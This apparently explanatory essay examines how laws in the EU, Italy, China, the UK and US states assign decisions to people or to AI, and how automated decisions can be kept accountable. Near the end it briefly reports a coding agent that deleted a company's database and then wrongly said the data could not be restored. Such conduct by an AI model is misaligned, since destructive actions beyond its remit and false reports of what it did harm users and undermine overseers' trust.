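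In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may automate a decision. The contract exception would then apply even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states left the change out. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but Article 22 remains unchanged for now. Talks can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

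The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products. Article 14 (reproduced with the July 2026 amendments in the European Commission's *Article 14*) covers "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess people for public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

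None of this requires a person to make each decision. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, so an agency might let the system decide claims while a supervisor monitors the results. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, since a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion.

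Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, it moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the postponement and says that other high-risk rules won't apply until 2028.

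*The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act does not directly address what legal basis an automated ruling needs, or how an authority can give reasons for a ruling that came from an opaque system, so public bodies will have to look elsewhere for those answers. The Act does entitle people to an explanation from the organisation of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. A claimant could learn from this explanation why she lost without anyone having to defend the result.

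### Judges

The EU is stricter about courts. According to Recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". "Human-driven" is a looser term than "human", and a recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* shows how much the Act still permits, including a system that drafts whole decisions in small claims. The Commission classes this system as high-risk because it comes so close to making the decision, but courts may use it if they and its maker meet the Act's duties. A busy judge could then approve draft after draft. Another example is a system that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists facts she has not addressed. The high-risk duties don't apply to this system as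 long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve those facts. This lighter treatment favours courts in which the judge forms her own view first. Working in that order also protects her better against automation bias.

Italy has gone further than the recital. Its *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Italian Parliament, 2025), in force since 10 October 2025, aims at a human-centred use of AI. Article 15 reserves to the magistrate every decision on what the law means, what the facts and evidence show, and what the court should order. In July 2026 the judiciary's governing body began to let magistrates try AI on real case files, and distinguished reconstructing what a file contains from evaluating it. That distinction will be hard to maintain, because summarising a file counts as reconstruction but also involves judging what matters. A summary that leaves out an offender's child, for example, treats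 the child as irrelevant. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the Italian rules, particularly in criminal trials.

China's Supreme People's Court set out the clearest permanent bar in an opinion of December 2022, which says that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only for reference, or not use it at all, and they bear the responsibility for the judgment. This is close to Weizenbaum's position in 1976. Practice may be less clear-cut. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. If some courts still work this way, a tired judge there has the same reason to agree with the system as an examiner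 who must write a page for every override.

Some lawyers want people to have a right to a human judge. Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* argues that international fair-trial guarantees already imply this right. The European Convention on Human Rights provides for an "independent and impartial tribunal", and its drafters in 1950 had no reason to add that the tribunal must be human. Farooqui also cites Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on judicial independence, who holds that the right to such a tribunal requires access to a human judge.

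The proposals differ in strictness. Farooqui would accept a ruling that human judges have "made or superintended", which might allow one judge to supervise a machine that decides thousands of cases. The body representing Europe's bar associations wants to stop judges from delegating any part of a decision to an AI tool. Taken literally, this would rule out the small-claims drafts that the Commission permits.

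English judges have been more willing to distinguish between kinds of case. In 2024 Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls was head of civil justice in England and Wales, warned that existing regulation was probably unable to prevent inappropriate use of AI in life-changing decisions (reported by Law Gazette). In February 2026 he said that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives. But he also wanted an urgent answer on when someone should be able to consent to a machine's ruling, as New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports. A speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales in May 2026 takes up the point that machines can decide routine legal questions far faster and more cheaply, and cites in support a French report that recommends considering algorithms for calculating personal injury compensation.

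A damages award can determine whether an injured person can afford care for the rest of her life, so it is a high-stakes decision even when the arithmetic is routine. The better argument for automation is that tables and past awards leave little to judge in many cases, and that claimants can agree to it, though their consent means less if the alternative is a two-year wait for a judge.

### Officials, doctors, therapists and employers

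Italy's law also covers public offices. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) summarises the rule as allowing AI only as a support tool that cannot replace a human being's assessment and decision. The text adds that the person who decides remains solely responsible for the ruling. This gives the claimant someone to question. But an examiner with ten minutes for each file would also be solely responsible in law for a system that her managers chose, which would put her in a moral crumple zone.

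Italian doctors also keep the final decision, and patients have a right to know that AI was involved, according to Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025). For lawyers, accountants and other professionals, MediaLaws' *Trust at the core* says that AI may perform only supporting tasks and that their own intellectual work must prevail. The law doesn't provide a way to measure whether it does. If a lawyer spends ten minutes correcting a contract that AI drafted in one minute, those corrections may account for all of the value to the client or almost none of it.

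American doctors' organisations have also taken positions, which guide their members but are not legally binding. The American Medical Association's 2026 framework describes five enduring responsibilities of physicians. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) reports that the framework treats physicians' trust, judgment and ethical conduct as the foundation of patient care. The association worked on it with the Digital Medicine Society and added a roadmap for patients, policymakers and those who pay for care. The framework lists what doctors must continue to do, but that does not by itself settle which decisions a machine may make.

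The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, is more specific. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) sets out the college's position that AI should "complement and not supplant" doctors' decision-making and that developers must be accountable for how their models perform. In a September 2026 paper, the college accepted some autonomous AI. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), it wants this to be rare, confined to simple, low-risk decisions, and always open to a clinician's involvement.

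The 2026 paper also addresses the working conditions that doctors need to exercise good judgment. It treats the loss of skill as an ethical problem, because patients suffer when a system errs and the doctor can no longer recognize the error. It says that time saved by AI should be spent with patients, not used to see more of them. But hospitals set doctors' schedules, so an individual member of the college may be unable to follow this advice.

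Illinois has gone furthest in restricting AI in therapy. A state law of August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions independently. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

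The Illinois law is stricter than a support-only rule in that it bans AI from holding therapeutic conversations even when nobody is making a decision. As under a support-only rule, though, a therapist could still approve an AI-drafted plan after only a glance. The law's drawbacks fall mostly on people who cannot find or afford a therapist. Many of them will probably turn to general chatbots, which companies do not advertise as therapy, and may have less protection than a regulated service would have given them.

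In September 2026 California barred employers from firing workers on the decision of AI alone. A manager who confirms every dismissal the software proposes could still comply with the wording of such a ban. The EU's highest court faced the same problem over the German credit scores, where the lender formally made the decision but almost always followed the score. A bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in October 2025 shows one way to strengthen the ban. It would have required an employer that relied mainly on a system's output to have a human reviewer look for other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file and supervisors' evaluations.

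The EU has a similar rule for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can also demand written reasons and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, warns that weakening the GDPR could undermine such rights, because workers use the GDPR to get the records they need as evidence. A courier who cannot find out what the system recorded about her may lose her challenge to a suspension.

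### Weapons

Military rules on killing reserve fewer decisions to people than their wording suggests. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. For many such weapons, senior officials must review the design before development and again before use. The human judgment may therefore come months before the attack and concern a type of situation, much as legislators who design automated sentencing consider defendants in general.

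Governments have met in Geneva for about a decade to discuss a treaty on autonomous weapons, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Recent drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group drafting the text works by consensus, so a single military power can block stronger wording. The group is due to report to a conference in November 2026.

### Letting AI decide

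The United Kingdom kept a copy of Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on this took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result if she asks. The Act counts a decision as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an empty sign-off should not exempt an organisation from these duties.

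The old restrictions still partly apply to sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation that uses such data needs the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. The reform therefore changes less for disability claims than for loans. Where it does apply, human involvement comes after the decision instead of before it, and people who don't ask for it may never get it.

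Utah has let AI make a medical decision that normally requires a prescriber. In January 2026 the state began a pilot with the company Doctronic, under a programme that relaxes rules for supervised experiments. A patient who already takes one of about 190 common drugs answers the system's questions, and the system can then renew the prescription without a doctor. The list excludes controlled drugs such as opioids, and the system is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a physician. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class.

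Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That result is encouraging, but it is the company's own and concerns a different task. The first 250 checks are more relevant. If doctors found no errors in them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or about 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. A rare but fatal drug interaction could easily be missing from the first 250 cases.

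Renewals are still a reasonable place to start. A doctor has already chosen the drug for this patient, and someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no appointment is available also faces a risk. The decision is fairly close to the simple, low-risk kind that the ACP would allow. But a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may need a lower dose of a drug she has taken safely for years, and she may not know that anything has changed. A proper evaluation would have to count such cases and the patients who avoided a gap in treatment, as well as how often doctors agreed with the system.

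Some makers of AI that diagnoses on its own have offered to accept liability. The best known is the company now called Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system from the 2018 trial. The company's founder, Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability and carry malpractice insurance, as long as clinics use the systems as directed. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy in 2019, reasoning that developers are best placed to manage the risk of a misdiagnosis by their own system.

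This divides responsibility between maker and user in the same way as Matthias's candle example. It also spares a general practitioner from becoming a liability sink for a result she cannot check. But a patient whose disease is missed may get less from the promise than it seems to offer. In the trial, the system missed about 13 of every 100 patients who had the disease, so it could miss another and still be performing as its maker described. If the maker pays only for malfunctions, that patient receives nothing.

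The table compares these rules. People can still use ordinary courts and appeals in most cases, so the last column lists only the options most relevant to the person affected.

| Rule or arrangement | Who decides | What AI may do | Who answers | Remedy for the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, unless contract, law or explicit consent permits automation | Advise, or decide under an exception | The organisation using the data | Human intervention and a chance to contest, or the safeguards in the authorising law |
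| EU AI Act | A judge in court; elsewhere the Act mostly leaves this open | Draft and recommend, and in some fields decide under oversight | The maker for the design, the user for supervision | An explanation of AI's part in the decision |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | The magistrate, doctor or official | Support | That person, and in public offices that person alone | Appeal or a claim; patients and clients learn that AI was used |
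| China, 2022 opinion | The judge | Provide material for reference | The judge | Appeal |
| Illinois, 2025 | A licensed therapist | Paperwork, and drafts that the therapist approves | The therapist or the company offering therapy | A complaint to the state, which can impose fines |
| California, 2026 | The employer, through a person | Inform a dismissal | The employer | A complaint against the employer |
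| UK, 2025 Act | AI may, with stricter conditions for sensitive data | Decide | The organisation | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and contest |
| Utah pilot | AI, after the first 250 renewals in a class | Renew listed drugs | Doctronic and its insurer | A doctor for doubtful cases, or a claim against the company |
| Autonomous eye screening | AI | Refer a patient or clear her | The maker, if the clinic follows the directions | Compensation, if the maker's promise covers the error |

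### Keeping automated decisions accountable

An agency that lets AI decide can still arrange for people to review the rulings, answer for the system, pay for its errors or stop it. Of the cases in *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), the most encouraging for such arrangements involves Air Canada, whose website chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that Moffatt had an identifiable loss, a single cause and a tribunal to go to, which many victims lack.

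Human review on appeal is the most familiar arrangement. A claimant whom the system refuses can ask an official or tribunal to decide her case again. The new decision is attributable to whoever makes it, and that person can give her reasons for it, which provides answerability. The tribunal's power over the agency is institutional accountability. Review doesn't compensate her for the months of waiting unless another rule provides for it, and a reviewer with fifty other appeals may never come to care about her case.

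Its main weakness is that it reaches only people who appeal. Suppose the agency's system wrongly refuses 1,500 people a year. If 40% of them appeal and reviewers correct 70% of those refusals, 420 people get their money and 1,080 do not. The people who don't appeal probably include the sickest. An agency can reduce this loss by automatically sending every refusal of a seriously ill claimant to a human reviewer.

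People can also win appeals one at a time without changing the system. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaging a person's yearly income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal against them but kept sending the same kind of debt to other people until 2019. To prevent this, a law could require an agency that loses on a general point to reopen every similar case.

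A named senior officer who answers for the system, like the operations director in Kiener's proposal, would have a reason to look for such patterns. British banking has worked this way since 2016. Each senior manager has written responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who does not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. TSB paid fines of £48.65 million and about £33 million in redress. In 2023 a regulator also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB managed its main supplier properly.

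Abarca had left the bank by then, but leaving did not protect him as it did some of the Robodebt officials. An arrangement like this secures answerability for the system and institutional accountability, and makes the choice to use the system attributable to a particular person. It may encourage personal ownership if that person meets the people her system has harmed. But she is liable only if she was at fault, so if she took reasonable steps, a victim may get an explanation from her but no money.

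She also cannot say why the system refused a particular claimant, beyond what its records show. These records need to date from the time of the decision, because an officer who relied on the system's later account of a ruling could unintentionally mislead a claimant. Medsker and Virmani describe a coding agent that deleted a company's database and then told the user that he could not restore it, although he managed to recover the data himself. The agency might also appoint someone with an impressive title but no power over the budget or the software, who would then become the crumple zone in place of more junior staff.

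Under strict liability with insurance, the agency or the maker would pay for every wrongful refusal or missed disease, whether or not anyone was careless. The woman with the relapsing illness could recover her eight months of benefit and her rent arrears without proving what the engineers should have known. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the system and charge more for a bad one. Of the five senses, this arrangement provides only the compensation part of liability, though a disputed claim may also bring the agency before a court.

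Existing law covers only part of this. The EU withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, as Medsker and Virmani note. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for injury or property damage caused by defective software, even without proof of fault. Victims must still show that the product was defective, though courts can presume this in some complex cases. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it might help a patient whose device failed but would not cover a claimant's unpaid rent.

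Compensation can also lead an agency to treat errors as a running cost. If it pays £4,000 for each of 1,500 wrongful refusals a year, the total is £6 million, and managers may decide that a £10 million repair can wait. They will wait even longer if few victims discover the error and claim. A settlement may also require silence, which would keep later claimants from learning about it. Strict liability therefore works badly for a wrongful prison sentence and best where harm is easy to detect and money can largely make up for it.

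Independent audit is the arrangement best suited to catching errors that nobody reports. An auditor can test the system on claimants with relapsing illnesses before it refuses any of them, compare results between groups and check whether corrections worked. This comes close to Huq's idea of a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If the auditor can demand an explanation and suspend the system, it is a forum in Bovens's sense, and the agency is institutionally accountable to it for the system as a whole. But the auditor owes nothing to an individual claimant, and suspending the system does not compensate her.

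Audits without enforcement achieve little. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an annual independent bias audit of software that screens job applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit did not show that an employer had broken the law. A stronger scheme would put all such software on a public register and stop employers from choosing their own auditor.

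The power to suspend the system also depends on having people who can take over its work. If the agency has dismissed its examiners, nobody gets a ruling while the system is off, so an auditor who finds that it wrongly refuses 3% of claims may reasonably decide to leave it on. The agency would have to keep enough trained examiners to handle at least the urgent claims, and give them regular cases to keep up their skills. Their salaries are part of the cost of letting AI decide, and an agency that automates to save money will be tempted to cut them first.
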